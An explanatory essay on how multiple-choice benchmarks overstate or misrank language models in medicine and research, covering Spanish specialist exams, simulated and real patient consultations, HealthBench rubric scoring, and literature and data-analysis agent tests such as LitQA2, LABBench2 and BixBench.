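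Spain uses national multiple-choice exams to select doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialist training. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 on the January 2026 exams. The study ran each with a neutral and an expert prompt, making 12 configurations.

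The best of the 12 configurations answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. The eight that used GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus all scored between 93.4% and 94.8%, with overlapping margins of error. Of the 828 questions with complete data, all 12 were right on the same 668 and wrong on the same 10, so the ranking depended on the other 150.

So few questions separate the models that chance can change their order. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2's highest reasoning-effort setting did best in medicine and pharmacy. The medium setting led in psychology and the lowest led in nursing, each by one question.

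The researchers also compared which questions were hard for people and for models. For each question, they calculated the share of candidates who answered correctly, excluding blanks, and the share of the 12 model configurations that did. The Spearman correlation between the two shares was 0.40.

Scores near the ceiling lower this correlation, because the 668 questions that every configuration got right are tied. To estimate the effect, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that did worse on the same questions as the candidates but were uniformly better overall. The simulated correlation averaged 0.63, and none of the 2,000 simulations gave one as low as 0.40. The ceiling therefore explains only part of the weak match. Every configuration also correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, compared with about 51 such questions in the simulation.

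The models' mistakes were less unusual. When a model was wrong, it chose the wrong option that candidates chose most often 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if it had picked among the wrong options in proportion to their popularity with candidates.

Simple cues in the wording are unlikely to explain the high scores. A small classifier that used 11 surface features, such as the length of each option and the words it shared with the question, chose the correct answer 34.4% of the time. Always choosing the longest option scored 34.6%, and random guessing would score 25%. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers found no clear sign that the models did better on questions the classifier could solve. A trained language model might find subtler cues, as Chandak's classifier did in other question sets.

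García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they asked no open questions, so their results don't show how the models would do without answer options. The results do weaken comparisons between models and people. Examiners choose questions that separate human candidates, but many of the questions that are hardest for people are easy for models. A model's higher score on the examination therefore doesn't show that it is a better doctor than the person it outscored, or even that it has the same strengths.

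### Which comparisons the ranking supports

A multiple-choice ranking is good enough to rule out weak models. If one model leads another by more than ten points on the same questions, with the same prompt and working answer extraction, it will probably also answer more open-ended questions correctly. The ten-point figure comes from a single set of questions about patient records, so it is only a rough guide.

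Leads of five to ten points need more caution, especially between different kinds of model. In *From Small to Large*, MedGemma 27B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 8.7 points with answer options and trailed it by 1.4 points without them. Rankings could also reverse between a reasoning model and an ordinary one, or between a compressed model and an uncompressed one. Showing the options only after a model has finished reasoning should reduce this risk for models that can follow that procedure.

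Multiple-choice rankings are a poor basis for choosing between models that score within about five points of each other, as almost all recent models do on MedQA. Someone choosing among those models would learn more by testing them on a few hundred open-ended questions in the subject they care about.

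## From examination questions to medical advice

Giving useful medical advice takes more than answering an open question correctly. Suppose a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. An examination question about him would mention his stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a model that named a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed on the surface of the brain) would get the mark. But the student might type only that his head really hurts. The model has to ask about other symptoms, explain what might be wrong and how certain the diagnosis is, and tell him to get emergency care. He also has to understand the reply and act on it.

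### The same cases in conversation

Johri, Jeong and colleagues built a test called CRAFT-MD that separates some of these steps (*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, 2025). They asked four models to diagnose 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, with and without four answer options. They then gave each case to a second language model, which played the patient and answered in everyday language. The tested model had to ask questions until it was confident enough to make a diagnosis.

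| Model | Written case, with options | Written case, open | Conversation, with options | Conversation, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 37.5% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 22.2% | 42.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 16.9% | 31.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points without the answer options and by another 22 when a conversation replaced the written case. The models tested are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

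To find out why conversation was harder, the researchers rewrote each conversation as a single paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. This raised GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy from 62.7% to 66.9%, still 15 points below its score on the original cases. Having information scattered across the conversation explains about 4 of the 19 points GPT-4 lost. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from facts the model never obtained. Dermatologists who read a sample of conversations about skin diseases judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of them, and Mistral in 9%.

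The open-ended scores are somewhat too low because some of the public cases didn't give enough information to answer without the options. On the skin cases, dermatologists scored 86% with options and 87% without, although they were unsure about many cases that lacked a picture. People lost accuracy on FreeMedQA when the options were removed, so the effect on people evidently depends on who answers and which questions they get.

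### Newer models also stop asking too early

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 15 models and 1,387 cases. Each model gave an open-ended diagnosis for each case twice, once from a complete structured record and once after questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in conversation. GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 63.5% to 24.7%. The best model in conversation, Kimi-K2.5, reached 42%. Phi-4 had the smallest fall, but it had diagnosed only 33% of cases correctly from the complete records.

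For most models, at least 90% of questions were relevant, yet the models uncovered only 10–37% of the record and often stopped before using all their turns. Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, and Kimi-K2.5 did best after uncovering only 14% of the record. Many facts in a record don't matter for the diagnosis, so choosing the right questions matters more than covering everything. The patient's way of speaking also affected accuracy, which differed by 7–8 points between simulated patients with the least and the most education, even though the medical facts were the same.

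In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases, with no patient taking part. Each case had three rounds, and the models had to request test results one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%. On average, the models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which included molecular results needed to choose a treatment.

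Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that requesting more would have improved a given model's score, since a stronger model may be better at both requesting information and interpreting it. But a model can't use a genetic result it never requested, so requesting too little is a plausible cause of at least some errors.

### When members of the public ask

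In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested real people, who, unlike simulated patients, can leave questions unanswered or misread the advice. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each received one or two of ten medical scenarios, including the student with the headache. They were asked to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

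Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
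|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

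Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out facts needed for the diagnosis. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were on the doctors' lists. Participants had little success picking out the correct ones, as 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

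Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the haemorrhage. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints the message that got the right advice, in which the participant described a sudden headache as the worst ever.

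### Whether MedQA predicted the result

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The MedQA score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition in all 30 combinations of the ten scenarios and three models, and higher than the share who chose the right course of action in 26. MedQA scores and participant scores were largely uncorrelated, and in some combinations the MedQA score was above 80% while the participant score was below 20%.

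The MedQA score therefore predicted neither how often people would succeed nor in which scenarios. Three models are too few to show whether the score could still rank models by how much they help the public.

Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When language models played the participants, 60.7% of their final answers included a relevant condition, and how well they did in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did. CRAFT-MD and MedRoundsQA both rely on simulated patients, so their scores may overstate how well models would do in consultations with real ones.

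### Objections to the trial

The models in the trial are old, so its percentages are probably out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out written scenarios. A person with a real headache has more reason to read the chatbot's reply carefully and can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, though fear might make the conversation harder. The control group was acting too, so the acting doesn't explain why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than people without a chatbot.

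No comparable trial yet seems to show members of the public doing better with a current model. Results with clinicians are more encouraging. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites a deployment by OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health in which clinicians using an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians know which facts to report and can judge the suggestions, both of which the participants found difficult.

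### A letter or a recommendation in words

A test with fixed options can also understate the quality of a model's ordinary advice. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The study's prompt required the model to answer with a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and did not allow it to ask clarifying questions.

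In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used their own version of an asthma emergency to compare multiple-choice answers with answers in words. GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 correct with letters to 25 of 25 in words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

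On the 60 original cases, however, six models that received patient-style messages scored higher when they replied with a letter (84.4%) than when they replied freely (78.7%). In the four clear emergencies, the under-triage rate was 21% with letters and 50% with free replies.

All of those free replies recommended same-day care. The scale has no step between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges placed them in the less urgent category. Converting advice back into an answer letter can evidently create errors that are not in the advice.

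### How HealthBench scores a longer answer

HealthBench avoids letters by grading replies to 5,000 health conversations against rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe faults. A model judge, whose reliability needs its own check, decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is then:

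score = points from all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician's patient has haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, and is bleeding into a joint. The patient has received the missing clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still falling. The first reply below is from the researchers' own system, DR. INFO, and the other two are imaginary.

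| Criterion | Points | DR. INFO | Treatment only | Call for help only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Total | 25 available | −3 | 5 | 10 |
| Score | | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

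Without the negative criterion, the treatment-only reply would score 0.60 and rank above the reply that calls for help. The ranking therefore depends on the penalty the physicians chose.

### What a total can hide

The scoring steps that Ravichandran and colleagues describe raise any negative reply score to zero, so DR. INFO's −0.12 would count the same as an empty reply. On HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 queries from clinicians, evaluators apply this adjustment only to the final average, so a harmful reply still lowers the average.

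The choice of conversations affects the score even more. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the whole HealthBench set, 0.0% on a subset selected for difficulty and 88.7% on a subset that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which set was used.

The score also isn't the percentage of statements that are true. On HealthBench Professional, physicians' own answers scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Most of what the physicians wrote probably wasn't wrong, but they may have left more out. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. OpenAI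 built both HealthBench Professional and ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product that scored highest.

Other researchers have changed the scoring to stop the good parts of a reply from making up for dangerous ones. *WHBench* deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for failing a formatting criterion. *ClinConsensus* gives each case 30 criteria and awards nothing to a reply that meets fewer than 10. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without a stated link to medical evidence. It instead generates criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes the reasons for each criterion easier to check, though a guideline may not cover what a particular patient needs to know.

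*InclusionMed* (2026), a collaborative evaluation of 22 recent models, shows how uneven the skills behind a total score can be. The table gives some of its results on HealthBench Professional, and the last row covers its ten highest-ranked models.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Medical calculation | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 62.5 |
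| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Median of ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 47.0 | 48.8 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8.5 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on communication but 22.5 points lower on safety and ethics, a difference that a patient would find harder to notice.

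A small study suggests that patients miss such differences. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians rated the models clearly differently on accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

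### Right answers with false statements

A model can also choose the right option and justify it with a false claim. DeepSeek-V3, for example, invented facts about the fictional Glianorex while answering mostly correctly. In Bean and colleagues' trial, a relevant condition often appeared in the same conversation as irrelevant ones.

DxFiles, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, consists of 312 hospital cases. A reply earns credit only if its main diagnosis is correct and the case supports every other diagnosis it mentions. The single grade doesn't show how many replies failed only because of an unsupported extra diagnosis.

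There is little direct evidence on how common false explanations are, and some of it is reassuring. The physicians in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* flagged hallucinations in at most 0.7% of their ratings of each of the three models. But a right answer and a sound explanation don't always go together. Braitsch and colleagues graded the written reasoning of 17 models, and 91% of the samples met the threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. Across all 32 models in the study, only 48.7% of the diagnoses in the first round and 41.6% in the last were fully correct.

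Models with better-rated reasoning tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.56, so their summary goes too far in describing reasoning quality as unrelated to accuracy. A convincing explanation is some evidence that an answer is correct, but it can't replace checking it.

### Recognising what is missing

Some medical questions can't be answered well without more information. In one HealthBench conversation, a user demands a definite cause for a headache and refuses to give any more details. The rubric rewards a reply that expresses uncertainty and recommends seeking professional advice, whereas a multiple-choice question about the same headache would normally reward naming one cause.

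Even the latest models are relatively weak at gathering and clarifying information. *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria in HealthBench Professional into eight groups, and seven of the ten highest-ranked models did worst on the group for this skill. The median pass rate for that group was 66.1%, and GPT-6 Astra did best with 74.2%. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 often stopped asking questions too soon, and experts could identify a single most likely diagnosis from only 53% of its conversations.

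Forcing models to answer, as with GPT-5's guesses about images it had not seen, makes the problem look worse than it is. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let models reply freely to the four emergencies, 60% of the replies gave advice that depended on something the patient should check or report, such as whether symptoms were getting worse. A model that does this has detected that a fact is missing, but a test with a single reply can't show whether it would use the patient's answer well.

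### The order of models on exams and open tasks

*Medmarks* ranks models once on 19 tests that a program can grade, mostly multiple-choice, and again on open tasks graded by other models. Its main measure is a win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others across the tests. Eight of the twelve models in the open ranking are also among the top twelve on the program-graded tests.

| Model | Place on checkable tests | Win rate | Place on open tasks | Win rate |
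|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 0.663 | 8 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0.640 | 2 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 0.626 | 6 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0.624 | 1 | 0.639 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6 | 0.620 | 9 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 7 | 0.603 | 5 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3 | 8 | 0.598 | 3 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (high effort) | 11 | 0.587 | 4 | 0.551 |

The Spearman correlation between the two orders is −0.14, so for these eight models the first ranking is practically no help in predicting the second. They are all strong models with similar win rates, which makes changes of order likely. The three lowest models in the open ranking that don't appear in this table are smaller, and none reached the top twelve on the checkable tests, so the rankings are still roughly consistent on which models are weak.

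The open tasks differ in format and also test other skills, such as replying to patients and writing clinical notes. The choice of judges may also have affected the ranking. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, graded most of the open tasks, usually together with a model from another company, and OpenAI's models took the first two places.

The ranking of models can change again when they have to carry out a task. In *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the two reasoning tests. But when models had to retrieve information from patient records, place orders and document their work, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of the cases and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%.

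### The case for a minimum examination score

Adam Mahdi, a researcher on the public trial, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." This also supports keeping the examinations, because a model that lacks the information that a sudden headache can mean a haemorrhage can't warn the student, however good its questions are.

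Models that did poorly on tests without conversation also did poorly in conversation. In CRAFT-MD, the model with the highest multiple-choice score was also the best in open conversation, and the two with the lowest scores tied for last. In MedRoundsQA, Phi-4, Ministral 3 8B, OpenBioLLM and Baichuan-M2 each correctly diagnosed fewer than half of the cases from complete records, and none reached 20% in conversation. A developer can therefore use a cheap examination to reject a weak model before paying doctors to review its conversations or recruiting people to test it.

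Requiring a minimum score is fair only if the scoring program can read the model's answers. Command R+ would be ruled out by its near-zero MedQA score from Vals AI, yet in the public trial it mentioned a relevant condition to participants more often than GPT-4o or Llama 3 did.

The requirement also rules out very few leading models today. *InclusionMed* dropped three tests of medical knowledge because scores were too close to the maximum. A minimum score is more useful for small, new or newly modified models, because developers can't assume they have basic medical knowledge.

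## Question sets for research agents

An agent is a system in which a language model searches, runs code or uses other tools over several steps before it answers. An agent that searches the literature has to find the paper that reports the answer and read the right passage, but it doesn't need to know the answer in advance. An agent that analyses data has to calculate the answer. Multiple-choice questions can test both skills, but an agent can also choose the right option without using either.

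Suppose a question asks which of four genes a drug switched off in the muscles of old mice, and only one paper reports the result. An agent could pick the right gene in at least five ways:

| How the agent reaches the right option | Cites the right paper? | Right without searching? | Right without options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the paper and reads the result | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remembers the result from training | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
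| Finds other papers that rule out the distractors | No | No | No |
| Guesses from the options | No | Sometimes | No |
| Finds a web page that has copied the question and its answer | Perhaps | No | Yes |

All five kinds of correct answer count equally towards accuracy. Evaluators can check the citations, turn off search or remove the options, but no single check distinguishes all five. For example, a remembered or copied answer still gets full marks when the options are removed.

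### LitQA2 and its source check

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions. The researchers used it to develop PaperQA2, a literature-search agent. Experts wrote the questions from recent papers, mostly in biology. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The researchers dropped questions that an existing AI system or a human annotator could answer from another source.

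The question writers often took the wrong options, such as other genes, from the same paper as the correct answer. An agent that finds the paper but only skims it can therefore still choose wrongly. Every question also has the option "Insufficient information to answer this question", which is correct for some of them.

Each question comes from a known paper, so the researchers could check whether the agent cited that paper by comparing DOIs, which are permanent identifiers for articles. They define "recall" as the share of questions for which the agent cited the right paper.

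PaperQA2 starts with a keyword search and splits the papers it finds into passages. A language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance to the question. The agent can then search again or follow citations to and from the useful papers before writing an answer from the best summaries. It used an average of 14.5 papers per question.

### Precision and accuracy when an agent can abstain

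When an agent may decline to answer, evaluators need two figures. If R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and U the number of questions left unanswered, then:

precision = R/(R + W)

accuracy = R/(R + W + U)

Accuracy is therefore precision multiplied by the share of questions answered. PaperQA2 chose "insufficient information" on 21.9% of questions, so it answered about 78%. Its precision was 85.2%, and multiplying the two gives a figure close to its reported accuracy of 66.0%.

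Nine people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related science answered subsets of the same questions. They had about a week and could use any online tools except AI. Their precision was 73.8% and their accuracy 67.7%. The table converts these figures into approximate results per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Human experts | 68 | 24 | 8 |

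PaperQA2 and the experts gave about the same number of right answers, but the experts gave twice as many wrong ones. Skarlinski and colleagues call PaperQA2's precision superhuman, but they paid the experts a bonus for each right answer and report no deduction for wrong ones, so the experts had a reason to guess.

If the experts had skipped another 14 questions per 100, they would have answered as many as PaperQA2 did. Their precision would have been 78% if half of the 14 dropped answers were wrong, and 87% if all of them were. Part of PaperQA2's lead may therefore come from abstaining more often rather than from reading papers better.

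Developers can also trade accuracy against precision. PaperQA2 had its highest accuracy when it wrote each answer from five summaries and its highest precision when it used fifteen. A scientist who will check every answer might prefer five summaries, but others should prefer fifteen.

### The questions written later

The developers tuned PaperQA2 while testing it on the first 147 questions, so its design might have suited those questions unusually well. To check for this overfitting, they wrote another 101 questions after finishing most of the engineering. The table shows the results with three language models inside PaperQA2.

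| Model | Accuracy, first 147 | Accuracy, later 101 | Precision, first 147 | Precision, later 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.4% | 63.7% | 91.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0% | 54.5% | 93.9% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 59.4% | 93.2% | 83.0% |

Accuracy was nearly the same on the later questions as on the first set, and Skarlinski and colleagues conclude that they had not overfitted the system. But precision fell by about ten percentage points with every model. With GPT-4-Turbo, wrong answers rose from about 6% of all questions to 14%. The later questions may have had more tempting distractors, or the developers may have tuned the agent's decisions about when to abstain too closely to the first set.

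The later questions may also have cues in their options. The same team wrote both sets, so any habit that gave away the right option in the first set probably recurred in the second. Writers sometimes asked ChatGPT to suggest distractors, and trained classifiers can exploit patterns in options that language models write. Taking distractors from the source paper should reduce the problem, but it doesn't show how many questions an agent could answer from the options alone.

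PaperQA2 sometimes answered correctly without citing the intended paper. The researchers suggest that it found the same information elsewhere, used another source to rule out distractors, or became confident enough to guess. The source check can identify these answers but can't distinguish between the three explanations. A correct citation also doesn't show that the agent got the answer from the cited paper, since it could find the right paper, miss the relevant sentence and still choose the right option.

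In a third round of human testing, several people scored over 90% on questions where earlier participants had averaged 66.3%. The researchers found that some of the first 147 questions, which were available on GitHub, had spread to other websites, and a Google search now returned the answers. They excluded the affected results. PaperQA2 doesn't search Google, so the leak did not affect it, but newer agents that search the open web could find the same pages.

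### LitQA2 without its options

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a literature-search tool and a test of it on an open version of LitQA2. GPT-5.4 answered the questions under three conditions:

| Source of information | Share answered | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| The literature tool | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

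Without search, GPT-5.4 answered about one question in six correctly and never abstained. Search raised its accuracy by 53 to 61 percentage points, so most of its correct answers with search must have depended on what it found. This gain is much better evidence of literature-search skill than a multiple-choice score, though the web search could have found leaked questions.

Some agents now score even higher on LitQA2 when given the answer options. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that its agent, with either of two Qwen models, exceeded PaperQA2's accuracy by about 22 points, which would put it at about 88%. The agent's nine-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the literature tool doesn't show how much the options help, because the models and search systems also differ. The agent searches a local collection of papers, which may make the right paper easier to find.

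The same test also shows why a single figure isn't enough to judge an agent. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the agent was only 52.8% accurate but about as precise as PaperQA2, so a scientist could trust the answers it gave about as much as PaperQA2's but would get fewer of them. Of its 199 replies, 11 were empty, and each counted as a failure.

*MuninAI* lists PaperQA2 as trained on LitQA2 questions. This seems to be wrong for the 2024 version, which *Aviary* (2024) describes as untrained. The developers had used LitQA2 to tune design choices such as the number of summaries, which is different from training the language model on the questions.

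Evaluators can also test whether an agent finds the right paper without asking it for an answer. In *AstaBench* (2025), a search agent called PaperFinder receives only the text of each LitQA2 question, so the answer options can't help it. The main results cover the 85 questions whose source papers its index holds in full, since it can't search the full text of the others. This test doesn't measure whether the agent can read the paper correctly.

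### Open questions and program checks in LABBench2

LitQA2 was also part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology research tasks that used multiple choice to make grading easier. LAB-Bench's successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), contains more than 1,900 tasks. Its new literature set, LitQA3, has 168 open questions. The researchers wrote most of these from scratch and reworded some from LitQA2. Other tasks require the agent to find a particular patent, clinical trial or database entry.

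LABBench2 presents each question about a figure or table in three versions. The agent gets an image of the figure or table, the whole paper, or neither, in which case it has to find the paper itself. Accuracy was lower with the whole paper than with the image, and lower still when the agent had to find the paper. The question is open-ended and otherwise the same in each version, so these drops measure how hard it is to locate the information.

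Some laboratory tasks, such as designing primers for PCR, have many correct answers. PCR is a method for copying a stretch of DNA, and primers are short pieces of DNA that mark where the copying starts. Because many different pairs of primers can work, a program checks the agent's pair by simulating the reaction. The agent has to design the pair itself, whereas with four listed pairs it could have tested each one.

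In another 14 tasks, the agent must write a complete plan for assembling DNA molecules, giving the ingredients and steps in a simple formal language. A program then checks the parts and simulates the procedure. The program can accept any valid design, so no model is needed to judge the answers. However, the simulation may be inaccurate, and a plan that passes could still fail in the laboratory.

### Why scores fell by 26 to 46 points

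Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, including open answers and the need to find papers or work with files. They are probably right, but their comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

The researchers wrote mostly new questions, removed the options, hid the sources in many tasks, lengthened the laboratory protocols and chose more obscure databases. Any of these changes could lower scores. Removing the options alone would lower the expected score of a model that knows 40% of the answers from 55% to 40%, because it could no longer guess blindly among four options on the rest.

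A technical problem also artificially lowered some of GPT-5.2 Pro's new scores on the versions with files, because its interface did not accept the file types that some DNA tasks needed. But for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools, assembly tasks were easier with files than with thousands of DNA letters pasted into the prompt.

To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to ask the LitQA3 questions with and without answer options while giving the models the same search tools. The published drop in scores supports only the narrower conclusion that a high score on LAB-Bench does not mean a model will do well when it has to find the source and produce the answer itself.

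### BixBench's three scoring modes

Mitchener and colleagues introduced BixBench in 2025 to test agents that analyse biological data. In a typical question, the agent must work out what percentage of the genes that change their activity in one bacterial strain also do so in another. The agent receives the data files, writes and runs its own code, and reports a number.

BixBench can score the same work in three ways. In the open mode, a model judge compares the agent's answer with an expert's reference answer. In the other two, a second model converts the open answer into one of the listed options, with or without "insufficient information" as an extra choice. The agent does not see the options while it works.

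The original procedure gives the second model the agent's answer, the agent's code and results, and the options. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version without the code and results. They tested only the data-analysis agent from Deep Research, their own multi-agent system, which has separate agents for planning and literature search. The table also includes scores they cite for earlier systems.

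| System | Open | Options with refusal | Options without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | about 0% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | | 21% | 33% |
| Claude | | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 22.9% | | |
| K-Dense Analyst | 34.4% | | |
| Edison | | | 46% |
| Deep Research | 48.8% | 55.1% | 64.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the older multiple-choice scores come from other evaluations. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion method changes what the multiple-choice score measures. They consider the open score the closest to real scientific work.

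With the refusal option, GPT-4o and Claude scored little better than blind guessing, but they weren't necessarily guessing. An agent that answered only a quarter of the questions and got 84% of those right would also have an accuracy of 21%. Precision would distinguish a careful agent from a guesser, but these figures are only for accuracy.

*CoRefine* (2026) gave models the BixBench questions and options but no data to analyse. One model still scored 38.5%, well above the 25% expected by chance and close to the 40% that the Claude agent achieved with the data. The models and procedures differ, but the result shows that a score near 40% isn't good evidence that an agent can analyse data.

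When the researchers added a refusal option, the model's score fell to 3.4%. *CoRefine* calls this overconservative. But most of these questions ask for a number that can only come from the missing data, so "insufficient information" was usually the honest answer. The score is low mainly because the marking scheme counts that answer as wrong.

### How a wrong number becomes a right option

Weidener and colleagues published results for each question, which show what the second model did with the agent's answers. The table gives examples.

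| Agent's answer | Reference answer | Options | Choice with refusal | Choice without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 166 | 137, 166, 190, 464 | Insufficient information | 166 (right) |
| 3.87 | 3.83 | 2.88, 3.46, 3.83, 4.80 | Insufficient information | 3.83 (right) |
| 0.864 | 0.88–1.0 | 0.50–0.56, 0.70–0.75, 0.81–0.85, 0.88–1.0 | 0.88–1.0 (right) | 0.88–1.0 (right) |
| 1,764 | 2,118 | 177, 472, 1,766, 2,118 | Insufficient information | 1,766 (wrong) |
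| Cannot be determined | 19 | 12, 19, 25, 33 | Insufficient information | 12 (wrong) |

In the first three rows, the judge marked the open answer wrong, but the second model converted it to the correct option. In the last row, the agent gave no answer, but the second model still had to pick an option. Forced choices like this will sometimes be correct by chance.

One question seems faulty. It calls for the number of pathways related to oxidative stress in a list of twenty, but the reference answer is 0.000425. The agent answered 1, and the judge marked it wrong. The second model then chose 0.000425 from four similarly small numbers, and Deep Research received credit.

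Blind guessing can account for most of the difference between the open score and the score without refusal. If the agent had guessed blindly among four options on the questions it got wrong, its open score would have risen to 48.8 + 51.2/4 = 61.6%. Its actual score without refusal was 64.4%, 2.8 points higher. The agent never saw the options, so it couldn't use them to correct its calculation, as reasoning models often can in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

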